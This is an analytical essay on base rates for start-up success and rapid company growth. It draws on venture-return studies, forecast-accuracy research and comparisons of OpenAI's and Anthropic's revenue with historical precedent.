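Y Combinator is a much more selective class, accepting about 1% of applicants. It is an accelerator, which puts batches of start-ups through a three-month programme and invests a little in each in return for shares. In July 2014, Altman (2014) reported in *YC Portfolio Stats* that 3 of its 716 companies (0.4%) were worth more than $1 billion, and warned that such interim valuations "aren't worth very much". A year later, Y Combinator's *YC Stats* gave 8 out of about 940 (0.9%). Its *Press & Media* page now lists more than 100 out of over 5,000 (about 2%).

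Broe puts the share of Y Combinator companies that become unicorns at 4.5%, and Y Combinator itself has advertised 5.5%, according to Fast Company's *How Y Combinator, champion of ‘little tech,’ became the biggest machine*. Yet Broe counts only a little over 90 unicorns among 4,939 companies, less than 2%. The higher rates presumably leave out recent batches, whose companies haven't had time to grow. The rate for older batches is more relevant to an investor who can wait ten years or more, though those batches took part when Y Combinator was smaller and some of its best markets were new.

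| Class | $100 million in yearly revenue | $1 billion in value | $1 billion in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new US employer firms | 0.02% to 0.05% | No full count; about 0.01% from venture-backed unicorns alone | No count |
| US venture-backed start-ups | No direct count; very roughly 1.5% to 2% | 0.07% (2013), under 1% (2023), 2.5% (seed-funded, 2025) | No count |
| Y Combinator companies | No count | About 2% of all batches; 4.5% to 5.5% in published rates | No count |

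The 0.01% in the first row is the 532 unicorns divided by the number of new firms over ten years. The calculation leaves out companies that grew without venture capital and treats the paper values as accurate.

The last column, which Hanson's founders need, is empty, but the unicorn counts set a loose upper limit on the missing figure. A company that earns $1 billion a year in profit will usually be worth well over $10 billion, and Cowboy Ventures valued 46% of its 2023 unicorns at less than $2 billion. Companies with profits of $1 billion must therefore be a small part of the unicorn total, and those with profits of several billion would be rarer still.

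### What investors and founders received

We can't work out what any one investor earned from a company's value. The largest set of figures on investors' returns comes from Correlation Ventures, a firm that uses statistics to choose its investments. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, published the firm's figures for more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Investors lost money in 65% of them, made at least five times their money in 10%, and made at least ten times in 4%. *The Tail That Wags the Dog* breaks down that top 4%. Of all financings, 2.5% returned ten to twenty times the investment, 1% returned twenty to fifty times, and 0.5%, about a hundred deals, returned fifty times or more. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reported that the percentages had barely changed when Correlation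 repeated the analysis five years later.

Kerr and colleagues counted companies instead of financings. They took every American start-up that raised its first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009 and compared what investors put in with what they got out. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money, but those 6% produced about half of all the money investors got back. Many acquisitions had no recorded sale price, so Kerr and colleagues assumed one, usually 1.5 times the investment. The pattern held under a wide range of other assumptions.

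Founders' payoffs are even more unequal. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2008) assembled records of 20,961 venture-backed companies, nearly all those funded in the United States between 1987 and 2008. They used each company's funding rounds to calculate how much of the final price its founders received after investors took their share. Seventy-three percent of founders received nothing, and about one in 2,900 (0.035%) received more than $1 billion.

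That is the closest these studies come to counting people who made billions from a small beginning. The rate is below one in 2,000, even though all these founders had already persuaded a venture firm to back them. An investor who put in $1 million for a smaller stake than the founder's would reach $1 billion less often. The figure depends on a handful of very large exits, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably.

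Estimates of the average founder's payoff also vary. The average was $3.6 million in the 2008 draft and $5.8 million in the published version (Hall and Woodward, 2010), although almost three-quarters of founders got nothing in both. When a few enormous results make up much of the total, the average depends heavily on how a researcher treats them.

### Estimating the share that return a thousandfold

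Venture returns have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody is fifty times as tall as the average, but one deal in 200 in Correlation's data returned at least fifty times the investment. That is the top band in the data, so the share returning a thousand times has to be extrapolated.

The simplest description of a heavy tail is a power law. It makes the share of deals that return at least x times the money

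P(x) = P(50) × (50/x)<sup>α</sup>

where P(50) is 0.5% and the exponent α determines how quickly large returns become rare. If α is 1, doubling the return halves the share of deals that reach it. If α is 2, doubling the return cuts the share to a quarter.

The lower bands give a rough estimate of α. The share of deals falls from 4% at ten times the money to 0.5% at fifty times. The share drops eightfold as the multiple rises fivefold, so α is ln 8 / ln 5, or about 1.3. The estimate is 1.4 between ten and twenty times, and 1.2 between twenty and fifty times. A thousand is twenty times fifty, so with α at 1.3, the share reaching a thousandfold is 0.5% divided by 20<sup>1.3</sup>, or about 0.01%.

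| Exponent α | Returns 1,000 times or more | Returns 2,000 times or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

A million dollars that becomes $2 billion has returned 2,000 times, so the right-hand column applies to the pitch. The founders' odds of one in 1,000 are about 24 times the estimate for α = 1.3. Even the break-even odds of one in 2,000 would require an exponent of about 0.6, half the lowest in the data.

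The table extrapolates a pattern seen between five and fifty times the money invested to 2,000 times, where there is almost no data to check it. At α = 1.3, Correlation's full set of 21,000 financings would contain about two that returned a thousandfold. Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the estimate by roughly a third, and no one can measure the exponent that precisely from rounded percentages.

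Counting financings rather than companies also lowers the estimate. A company that raises money five times appears up to five times in Correlation's data, and investors in its later rounds pay far too much per share to make a thousand times their money. If a third of the financings were first rounds and those rounds produced every thousandfold return, about one first round in 3,300 would return a thousand times the investment, and one in 8,000 would return 2,000 times. These rates are three times as high as the rates for all financings, but still too low to support the founders' forecast.

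A hit could, however, be worth much more than $2 billion. In a power law with α = 1.3, deals that return at least a thousandfold return 4,300 times the investment on average, which adds about 44 cents for each dollar invested across all deals. At α = 1.2 the figure is 82 cents, and at some lower α the thousandfold hits alone would cover the cost of all the failures. But much of this value comes from returns larger than any investor has seen. If no deal can return more than 10,000 times the investment, the figures drop to 27 cents at α = 1.3 and 39 cents at α = 1.2. The thousandfold hits therefore probably don't cover the cost of the failures, though that conclusion is less certain than the low odds of a hit suggest.

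### The first cheque and the rest of the money

Google is the usual example of a small investment that produced billions. Kerr and colleagues recount that the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in the company in 1999. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times its cost, by the time the firm had sold it in 2005. The deal is one of the most celebrated in the history of venture capital, but it began with more than a million dollars and returned well short of a thousandfold. The individuals who had backed Google a year earlier paid much less for their shares and earned an even higher return.

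Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fits Hanson's description better. Garry Tan, who now runs Y Combinator, invested $300,000 in it through a venture firm. Fast Company reports that the stake was worth $2.4 billion when Coinbase listed in 2021, and calls this a return of about 6,000 times, though its figures imply 8,000. For that investor, less than a million dollars became billions, at least on the day of the listing. Coinbase was worth $76 billion that November and about $32 billion when Cowboy Ventures wrote its update.

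Later investors paid for most of the staff, equipment and marketing that made the early shares valuable, so a fair measure of the return has to count their money too. Cowboy Ventures divides each unicorn's value by all the share capital it has raised. In 2013 the average ratio was 26 for companies that sold to businesses and 11 for those that sold to consumers. By 2023 it was 7 for both. That year's 532 unicorns were worth $1.5 trillion, or about $2.8 billion each, so the average one had turned roughly $400 million into $2.8 billion. Y Combinator's companies have taken in more than $145 billion, by Broe's count, and have created over $300 billion in market value. That is about two dollars for each dollar invested, or about four if the companies that are still private are worth their last valuations.

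A few whole companies have come close to growing a thousandfold. In 2013 ServiceNow, which sells software to businesses, was worth 60 times the capital it had raised, and by the ten-year update its market value had grown another 19-fold. That made it worth about 1,100 times the capital it had raised by 2013, roughly two decades after its founding. The figure overstates what its backers earned, because a company's market value also grows when it issues new shares. Workday was also worth 60 times the capital it had raised in 2013, but its market value had grown only fivefold since, for a total of about 300 times.

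A very small first investment can return a thousandfold quite often. Y Combinator used to pay $6,000 per founder for about 7% of a company, so a team of three received $18,000. If later share issues cut that 7% to 2%, and the company reached $1 billion, the stake would be worth $20 million, more than 1,100 times the investment. On those terms, nearly every company that reached $1 billion returned a thousandfold, and a few percent of Y Combinator's investments would have done so. Y Combinator now pays $500,000 for roughly the same share. After the same dilution, a $1 billion company would return only 40 times the investment, and a thousandfold return would need a company worth $25 billion.

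A million dollars has produced billions for a few early investors, but hardly ever for a venture as a whole, because the ventures that reached billions nearly always used far more than a million dollars. Hanson's founders need it to happen for both early investors and the venture as a whole.

### Failures that drop out of the record

Most sources of start-up data suffer from survivorship bias, the error of counting only the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. The firms that sell this data concentrate on funding rounds and successful exits, and they often miss shutdowns.

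In Hall and Woodward's records, counting failures halves the apparent share of start-ups that go public. Of their 20,961 companies, 2,010 went public, 5,331 were bought, and 3,181 were known to have closed with nothing for their owners. Another 3,904 had raised no money for more than five years and had no known outcome, so Hall and Woodward treated them as failures too. The remaining 6,535 were still too young to judge. Among only the companies that went public or were bought, 27% reached the stock market. Including the known failures lowers that share to 19%, and including the presumed failures lowers it to 14%.

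Prices are missing in the same way. As the economist John Cochrane explains, outsiders learn what a private company is worth only when it goes public, raises money or finds a buyer, and all of these are more likely after it has done well. The average of the known prices is therefore too high. Cochrane corrects for this by estimating both how the chance of seeing a price rises with a company's value and the value at which companies fail.

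Stories about missed chances also leave out the failures. The venture firm Bessemer, which passed on Google, keeps a humorous public list of the great companies it turned down. A list of every pitch it rejected would be much longer and would consist mostly of forgotten companies. A founder with a hockey-stick forecast would look much less promising when compared with that full list.

Other counts are too low because they miss some companies. Kedrosky warns that the databases can omit companies that reached $100 million and later disappeared in a merger or bankruptcy, and could only partly correct for this. Cowboy Ventures counts only companies less than about ten years old that are worth $1 billion on the day of the count. It therefore missed Stripe, Zoom, Snowflake and Coinbase in both 2013, when they had not yet reached $1 billion, and 2023, when they were too old. It also leaves out companies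 that passed $1 billion but fell back below it before the count. The share of start-ups that ever reach $1 billion is therefore higher than either count shows, though it is unclear by how much.

### Why venture investors can still make money

Venture capital relies on a few spectacular successes. It can work even though hockey sticks are rare, because an investor who holds many companies doesn't have to believe any one company's forecast. The CFA Institute (2026) gives an example with 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. The proceeds add up to $217 million (the article gives $260 million), so the investor more than doubles the money although most of the companies fail.

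Nothing in that portfolio comes near a thousandfold return. Without its best company, the rest still bring in $167 million. Real funds look similar. According to a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, deals that made more than ten times the money invested returned about 20 times on average in good funds and almost 70 times in the very best funds. Venture capital depends on rare successes, but successes of that size are at least a hundred times more common than the kind in Hanson's pitch.

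Holding many companies also protects a fund less than it might seem. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund making twenty investments with exactly average luck would get back about $206 million before fees, or around 10% a year. Almost half of that money would come from companies so successful that a fund of twenty investments would average fewer than one, and many real funds of that size would have none. If thousandfold returns occur once in 9,800 deals, a fund with 100 investments has about a 1% chance of holding one.

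Investors are also poor at predicting which of their companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, and the biggest winners had scored about the same as the failures. This supports Hanson's point that a coherent story is weak evidence. However, the data covered only companies the firm had already chosen, and the partners may have been much better at rejecting hopeless ones.

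Investors also improve their odds by paying in stages, as Kerr and colleagues show with a small example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. An early test has a one in ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then earn $890 on average after its cost, and if the result is bad, the investor can drop the project without spending the $110. The test is therefore worth buying at any price below $89.

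The same method would help the founders in Hanson's example. At a true chance of one in 10,000, their venture is worth $200,000 on average. If the investors first spend $100,000 on a test that rules out nine-tenths of the failures, and pay the other $900,000 only after a good result, their average cost falls to $190,000, slightly less than the venture is worth. But this works only if such a cheap test exists and never rejects a winner. Even then, to break even, the investors need a chance of success more than twice the one in 24,000 that the power law gives.

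## How long fast growth lasts in companies, and how steep forecasts turn out

A hockey-stick forecast comes true only if a company starts growing fast and keeps growing fast as it gets much bigger. The evidence on such growth is far better than the evidence on start-up investments, because thousands of listed companies have reported their sales for decades. But those companies had already done well enough to reach the stock market, so their record makes a founder's forecast look more likely to come true than the record of all small firms would.

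### Gibrat's rule

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, so a firm with $1 billion in sales is as likely to double as one with $1 million. He also assumed that growth in one year doesn't affect growth in the next, and that firms don't affect one another. Each year, a firm's size changes by a random percentage. After many years, firms that started at the same size become many small firms and a few enormous ones, which roughly matches the sizes of real firms. In this model, a firm with no special merit can become a giant through a long enough run of lucky years.

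Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, checked the rule against every listed US manufacturer from 1974 to 1993, following up a shorter paper that the same group had published in Nature. Average growth barely depended on size, as Gibrat had said, although some other studies do find a link. His model failed in other ways. It implies that the gap between small and large firms should keep widening, but the distribution of sizes hardly changed in twenty years. Growth rates also don't follow the bell curve that economists usually assumed. Let r be the natural logarithm of the factor by which a firm's sales change in a year, m its average and σ its standard deviation, which measures the spread. Then the distribution is close to

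p(r) = (1 / (√2·σ)) · e<sup>−√2·|r − m|/σ</sup>

On a logarithmic scale, this distribution looks like a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides. Very good and very bad years are more common than under a bell curve, and slightly more common in the real data than the tent shape implies.

The spread also narrows as firms get bigger. Amaral and colleagues found that σ is proportional to size raised to the power −0.20, so the spread is about 37% smaller for firms ten times larger. Suppose average growth is zero and σ is 0.5 for firms with $10 million in sales. The chance that sales at least double in a year is then ½·e<sup>−0.98/σ</sup>.

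| Yearly sales | σ | Chance of doubling in a year | Same chance under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.5 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 12 |
| $1 billion | 0.199 | 1 in 275 | 1 in 4,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.079 | About 1 in 500,000 | Practically zero |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. In *The Base Rate Book*, a Credit Suisse report on corporate growth, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) found that companies with more than $50 billion in sales grew by over 45% in a single year 1.3% of the time. That is ten or twenty times as often as the formula gives with these numbers. Takeovers, which add another company's sales overnight, may account for some of the difference. Even so, each of the ten doublings in a thousandfold rise is less likely to happen quickly than the one before.

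A large firm's growth varies less than a small firm's because its divisions have good and bad years at different times. If companies consisted of equal divisions that grew independently, the spread of growth rates would fall with the square root of company size. It falls much more slowly than that, partly because real divisions tend to rise and fall together. *Statistical models for company growth* suggests another reason, that a few large divisions may dominate a company, which leaves less to average out.

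### How quickly fast growth fades

Mauboussin and colleagues took the 1,000 most valuable companies in the world each year from 1950 to 2015, including companies that later disappeared. They grouped the companies by inflation-adjusted sales and measured how fast they grew over the following one to ten years.

| Starting sales | Median yearly growth over ten years | Over 45% in one year | Over 45% a year for five years | Over 45% a year for ten years |
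|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 9.8% | 15.1% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.3% | None |
| Over $50 billion | 1.1% | 1.3% | None | None |

Growth of 45% a year for ten years multiplies sales 41 times, far short of a thousandfold. Sales grew faster than that in 133 of 41,645 ten-year stretches, and 122 of those 133 began with sales below $325 million. The stretches overlap, so one company's boom can be counted several times. The 2.1% figure also overstates how often small firms grow this fast, because a company with such low sales gets into the world's 1,000 most valuable only if investors already expect a lot of it.

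In February 2015 Elon Musk said he hoped to increase Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company of that size in the data had grown by even 35% a year for that long. Tesla's sales were about $98 billion in 2024, less than half the roughly $230 billion that 50% annual growth would have produced. Tesla still grew about as fast as any company of its starting size had.

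A company's growth in one year only weakly predicts its growth in the next. Mauboussin and colleagues put the correlation at 0.30, so a company that beats the average by 20 percentage points this year should beat it by about 6 percentage points next year. Over three-year and five-year periods, the correlation is below 0.2.

A company's average growth over several years can be high because of one exceptional year, so Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, counted how many companies grew faster than the median several years in a row. They used US-listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in a typical year. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would beat the median five years in a row. In sales, 6.3% did, about twice what chance would give, but in profits only 3.0% did. Companies that had already beaten the median in profits for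 three years were no more likely than chance would predict to do so for three more, though in sales they were clearly more likely to.

The difference matters for Hanson's founders, who forecast demand but promise profits. A company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or opening more shops, but competition soon reduces its profit. The test is strict, since one below-median year ends a run, and even Microsoft fell just short of the median in 1994. But the finding holds when Chan and colleagues allow one such year in six: 9.9% of companies passed the test for profits, against 9.4% expected by chance. Two decades later, Sloan and Wang reported that most research still finds differences in growth of earnings per share largely unpredictable. Beating the median is a low bar, though, so these runs are weak evidence about companies that double every year.

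McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* covers much faster growth, among about 3,000 software and internet companies from 1980 to 2012. Twenty-eight percent reached $100 million in yearly sales, 3% reached $1 billion and 17 companies (0.6%) passed $4 billion. A later McKinsey count found 19 out of 3,197 above $4 billion and described all 3,197 as public companies. Counting only public companies presumably explains why 28% is so far above the 1.5% to 2% estimated earlier for start-ups with venture capital. The 28% is not a suitable estimate for a founder who has yet to sell anything.

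About 85% of the companies growing by more than 60% a year when they reached $100 million could not keep up that pace, and fewer than a quarter of those that slowed ever regained it. Yet the fastest group as a whole was eight times as likely to reach $1 billion as companies growing by less than 20%, and three times as likely as those growing by 20% to 60%. Across all three groups, about one company in nine went from $100 million to $1 billion. The fastest group made up a tenth of companies at $100 million, so its chance of reaching $1 billion must have been roughly 30% to 55%.

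### How forecasts compared with results

Stock analysts publish forecasts of how fast a company's profits will grow over the next three to five years. Each year from 1982, Chan and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by these forecasts and tracked what happened.

| Group by forecast | Median forecast, yearly growth | Median result over five years | Growth of the group as a portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
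| Lowest | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Third | 12.3% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Highest | 22.4% | 9.5% | 11.3% |

Profits rise by 175% in five years at 22.4% a year, but by only 57% at the 9.5% that the median company in the top group achieved. Even 9.5% is too generous, because it leaves out companies that disappeared, as 38% of the top group did between the first and fifth years. The last column accounts for these companies by treating each group as a portfolio in which larger companies weigh more and the money from any company that disappears moves into those that remain, which almost eliminates the ranking of the groups.

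Mauboussin and colleagues add that analysts' forecasts fall within too narrow a range. Forecasts of three-year sales growth in September 2016 had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual growth since 1950. It isn't clear that this shows overconfidence, because good forecasts should vary less than results do. If nobody could tell fast companies from slow ones in advance, the best forecast would be the same for every company. A standard deviation of 8.3 points is right only if the correlation between forecasts and results is about 0.44. That would be much higher than the correlation between past and later growth, so the forecasts may well have been too spread out.

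Companies' own long-range plans are harder to study because they are usually secret. *Strategy to beat the odds*, by McKinsey partners Bradley, Hirt and Smit (2018), shows the plans of one disguised multinational. The company forecast a breakout for 2011, but profits stayed flat. It made a new hockey-stick forecast in each of the next four years, while profits stayed roughly flat and eventually declined. A single company picked to make a point can't show how often such forecasts fail.

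Their figures on the world's 2,393 largest companies are more useful. They measured economic profit, which is what remains after a company pays investors and lenders the going rate for their money. The top fifth of companies earned nearly 90% of it. Of the companies that began in the middle three-fifths, 8% reached the top fifth within ten years and 14% fell to the bottom fifth. The chance of reaching the top fifth was 47% for companies that made three of five "big moves", such as frequent acquisitions or heavy investment. But one of these moves is raising gross profit margins into the top 30% of the industry, which is close to the success it is supposed to predict, so the 47% doesn't apply to a company that has only planned three big moves.

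Start-ups have to show their forecasts to investors, so researchers have more data on them. According to IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a study of American companies with venture capital found that profit forecasts were 35% too high after one year, 67% after three and 122% after five. Biotechnology companies overestimated their five-year revenue by 305%, and retailers by only 3%. Investors can compare a shop's prospects with those of other shops, but they have little to compare with an untested drug. The same study found that one-year revenue forecasts were slightly too low, but UNSW's *How investors and entrepreneurs can play an accurate forecasting game* (2021) reports that entrepreneurs overestimated the next year's revenue by about 22%. The studies agree more about long-range forecasts being too high than about first-year forecasts.

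The largest public set of steep forecasts comes from special-purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, which are listed shells that raise money and then merge with a private company to take it public. Companies merging with a SPAC believed that US law protected their forecasts from lawsuits, unlike forecasts in ordinary listings, and most published forecasts reaching years ahead. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts whose dates had passed. Its appendix gives 42% for one-year forecasts and 21% for two-year forecasts, though the second figure rests on just 39 cases.

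The average SPAC forecast implied revenue growth of 116% a year, while newly listed companies achieved 41%. A few companies with almost no initial revenue pull the forecast average up. In *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023) found a median forecast of 39% a year in a later sample. Over five years, though, the average forecast in the earlier study matched the 97th percentile of the growth newly listed companies had achieved.

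### Why steep plans keep being written

Steep forecasts come largely from competition for money. Bradley and colleagues describe managers who ask for twice the budget they need because they expect head office to halve it. These managers use the five-year plan to get the first year's budget, and they may have moved to another job before anyone checks the fifth year. SPAC sponsors have a similar incentive, because they receive about 20% of the shell's shares, which pay off only if a merger goes through. After the merger, only 38% of companies issued any forecast within a year, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead on average.

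Choosing between plans makes the problem worse even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten divisions all have true prospects of 10% growth, and their forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest forecast will be about 25% on average, so if head office funds the most promising plan, it will usually be disappointed. The effect is stronger for investors who choose from hundreds of pitches.

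People are also too optimistic when they have nobody to persuade. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 mostly small American firms to predict their next three months of revenue through a payments company, then checked the forecasts against the payments company's records. Firms were paid if they came within 10% of the result, but only 18% of forecasts were that close, and the average forecast was 16% too high. Firms also estimated the variance around their forecasts at about half its actual size, which is much better evidence of overconfidence than the spread of analysts' forecasts.

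In a randomised trial, offering the largest reward for accuracy, $400, removed about three-quarters of the average optimism, so people can tone down their forecasts when they are paid to be accurate. But each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by less than one percentage point, and the improvement was gone by the next survey. Removing the optimism did little to reduce the random errors, which were much larger.

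Thinking about similar cases can help temper optimistic forecasts, at least briefly. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which private equity investors predicted a return of almost 30% on a current deal, then recalled two similar deals that had returned about 20%. More than 80% of those who had predicted a higher return for the current deal than for the similar ones lowered their forecast when given the chance.

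Some steep forecasts do come true, and an investor who rejected all of them would have missed Google. Eight percent of middling companies reach the top, so an executive defending a hockey-stick forecast can cite a company that did.

### Too high is not the same as useless

A forecast can be much too high and still help an investor choose between companies. If every founder forecast exactly double the true figure, investors could halve the forecasts and rank the companies correctly. Forecasts that were right on average but unrelated to each company's results would be useless for choosing.

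Companies with higher analyst forecasts tend to grow faster, but by less than analysts expect. Median growth in the group with the highest forecasts was 7.5 percentage points higher than in the group with the lowest, less than half the 16.4 points that analysts had forecast. An investor could have predicted most of that 7.5-point gap from dividends alone, since companies that pay out less of their profit keep more to invest in growth. When each group is treated as a portfolio, the gap is only 3.3 points. On this evidence, if analysts forecast ten points more growth for one company than for another, a reasonable estimate of the actual difference is perhaps two to five points.

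Dambra and colleagues found that steeper forecasts in SPAC deals attracted more small investors, while professional investors showed no consistent response. Companies with steeper forecasts then had worse share returns over the next year and faced more lawsuits, and there was some evidence that they missed their revenue forecasts more often. These results don't show that the companies grew more slowly than the others, because a company can grow faster than its rivals and still disappoint investors who paid for even faster growth.

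Hanson's founders need a forecast that separates future winners from failures. If every eventual winner and half of the failures showed investors a hockey stick, seeing one would double the chance of success, from the earlier power-law estimate of one in 24,000 to one in 12,000. For that chance to reach the one in 2,000 at which investors break even, hockey sticks would have to be twelve times as common among winners as among failures. At most one failed venture in twelve could then have shown one, which is hard to believe when companies draw them so routinely.

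## OpenAI and Anthropic as tests of the company base rate

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI forecast revenue of $145 billion for 2029. Its revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, so the forecast implied a 39-fold rise in five years, or 108% a year. The average SPAC forecast was just as steep, but OpenAI already had billions in sales.

Mauboussin and Callahan compared OpenAI's forecast with the record of US public companies that began a five-year period with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. They found 18,897 such periods between 1950 and 2024. Sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. No company reached the 108% a year that OpenAI forecast, which is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average.

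On a bell curve, the odds of a result 9.5 standard deviations above the average are about one in 10<sup>21</sup>. That figure is unreliable because, as Mauboussin and Callahan warn, growth rates don't follow a bell curve. About 0.1% of companies grew by 55% to 60% a year, whereas a bell curve with this average and spread would put fewer than one in 300,000 in that range. On the tent-shaped curve that Amaral and colleagues found for yearly growth, the odds of the same result are about one in 1.4 million. Because the odds depend so heavily on the assumed curve, it is safer to rely on the plain count, which is zero out of 18,897.

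Measuring growth from a year later doesn't make OpenAI's forecast more plausible. The company expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and forecast $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 73% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found more than 16,400 five-year periods in which a company started with at least $6.5 billion in sales, and sales didn't grow that fast in any of them.

In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in revenue in 2028. It searched for companies that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years without relying on mergers, and found none. Seven US companies had done it within ten years, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch had no complete database and relied largely on asking AI chatbots and spot-checking their answers, so it may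 have missed a case.

Nvidia is the most encouraging precedent, because its revenue more than doubled two years in a row from a base of about $28 billion. Epoch found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a year from above $10 billion. Gilead's growth came from a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy's came from a spike in gas prices. Both companies' revenues levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

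Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, published in May 2026, responds to readers' questions about Mauboussin and Callahan's first paper, which concerned inflation, the choice of reference class and groundbreaking technologies. Inflation makes little difference. The historical growth rates aren't adjusted for it, so rising prices boosted companies' growth in the 1970s, yet they still came nowhere near 108%. New technology doesn't clearly set OpenAI apart either, since there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950. Most of the fastest-growing companies on record also achieved their growth by buying other companies. In OpenAI's favour, people have adopted its product very quickly, its sales were already growing fast, and companies that depend more on software and ideas than on factories have shown they can grow quickly. The follow-up calls the forecast highly improbable by historical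 standards but not unachievable.

### Estimating a rate from zero cases

A count of zero doesn't mean the chance is zero. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two standard ways to estimate the chance from such a count.

The rule of three gives an upper limit. Suppose each case has a chance p of success and the cases are independent. The chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pN</sup> when p is small. If p were large, a run of N failures would be very unlikely. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which such a run has only a 5% chance of happening:

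e<sup>−pN</sup> = 0.05, so pN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/N

Any rate above 3/N is hard to square with a count of zero, though the true rate could be far lower.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated p by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then averaging those values, weighted by how likely each is given the data. With s successes in N cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(N + 2), so with no successes it is 1/(N + 2). Before any data come in, the estimate is one half. A forecaster who starts out expecting low rates gets a smaller estimate from the same data.

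| What is counted | N | Rule of three (upper limit) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods | 18,897 | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,300 | 0.005%, or 1 in 18,900 |
| Distinct companies | 2,229 | 0.13%, or 1 in 740 | 0.045%, or 1 in 2,230 |

The two rows come from the same data. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, about 8.5 per company, and many of them overlap. A company's record for 1990 to 1995 shares four of its five years with its record for 1991 to 1996, so the second record adds little. Both formulas assume independent cases, so the number of companies is the better choice for N. That choice is slightly too strict, because a company that stays in the size range for decades provides several separate five-year periods. But without overlap there would be only about 3,800 periods, and even those would not be fully independent, because companies in the same industry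 or the same boom tend to rise and fall together.

Mauboussin and Callahan write that both methods give a chance of less than 0.1%. That is true if N is the number of periods, but if N is the number of companies, the rule of three gives 0.13%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the figure Hanson's founders claimed, the chance of finding no success among 2,229 independent companies would be about 11%. So 75 years of data on American companies can't quite rule out odds of one in 1,000.

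These rates also apply to a company chosen at random from the size range, and OpenAI was not typical, since its revenue was growing by about 250% in 2025. A narrower class would be the four US companies that, by Epoch's count, went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere, Uber and Google. None of them reached $100 billion in the next three years, and only Google ever has. Laplace's formula then gives one in six, or 17%, and the upper limit is 53% (the shortcut 3/N doesn't work for so few cases). Most of the jump from 0.045% to 17% comes from having only four cases, which are too few to constrain the answer much.

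### Anthropic's revenue

While OpenAI's forecast was attracting attention, its rival Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI had planned to. Anthropic, founded in 2021, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law required it to publish its accounts beforehand in a filing called an S-1, so its figures are now much more reliable than OpenAI's.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an October leak that put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The amended filing replaced that figure with $16.956 billion, just over twelve times revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

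| Quarter | Revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | About $0.4 billion | |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | Roughly 90% |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Fourth, 2025 | Probably $1.4 to $2.3 billion | |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | About 85% a quarter since the third quarter of 2025 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

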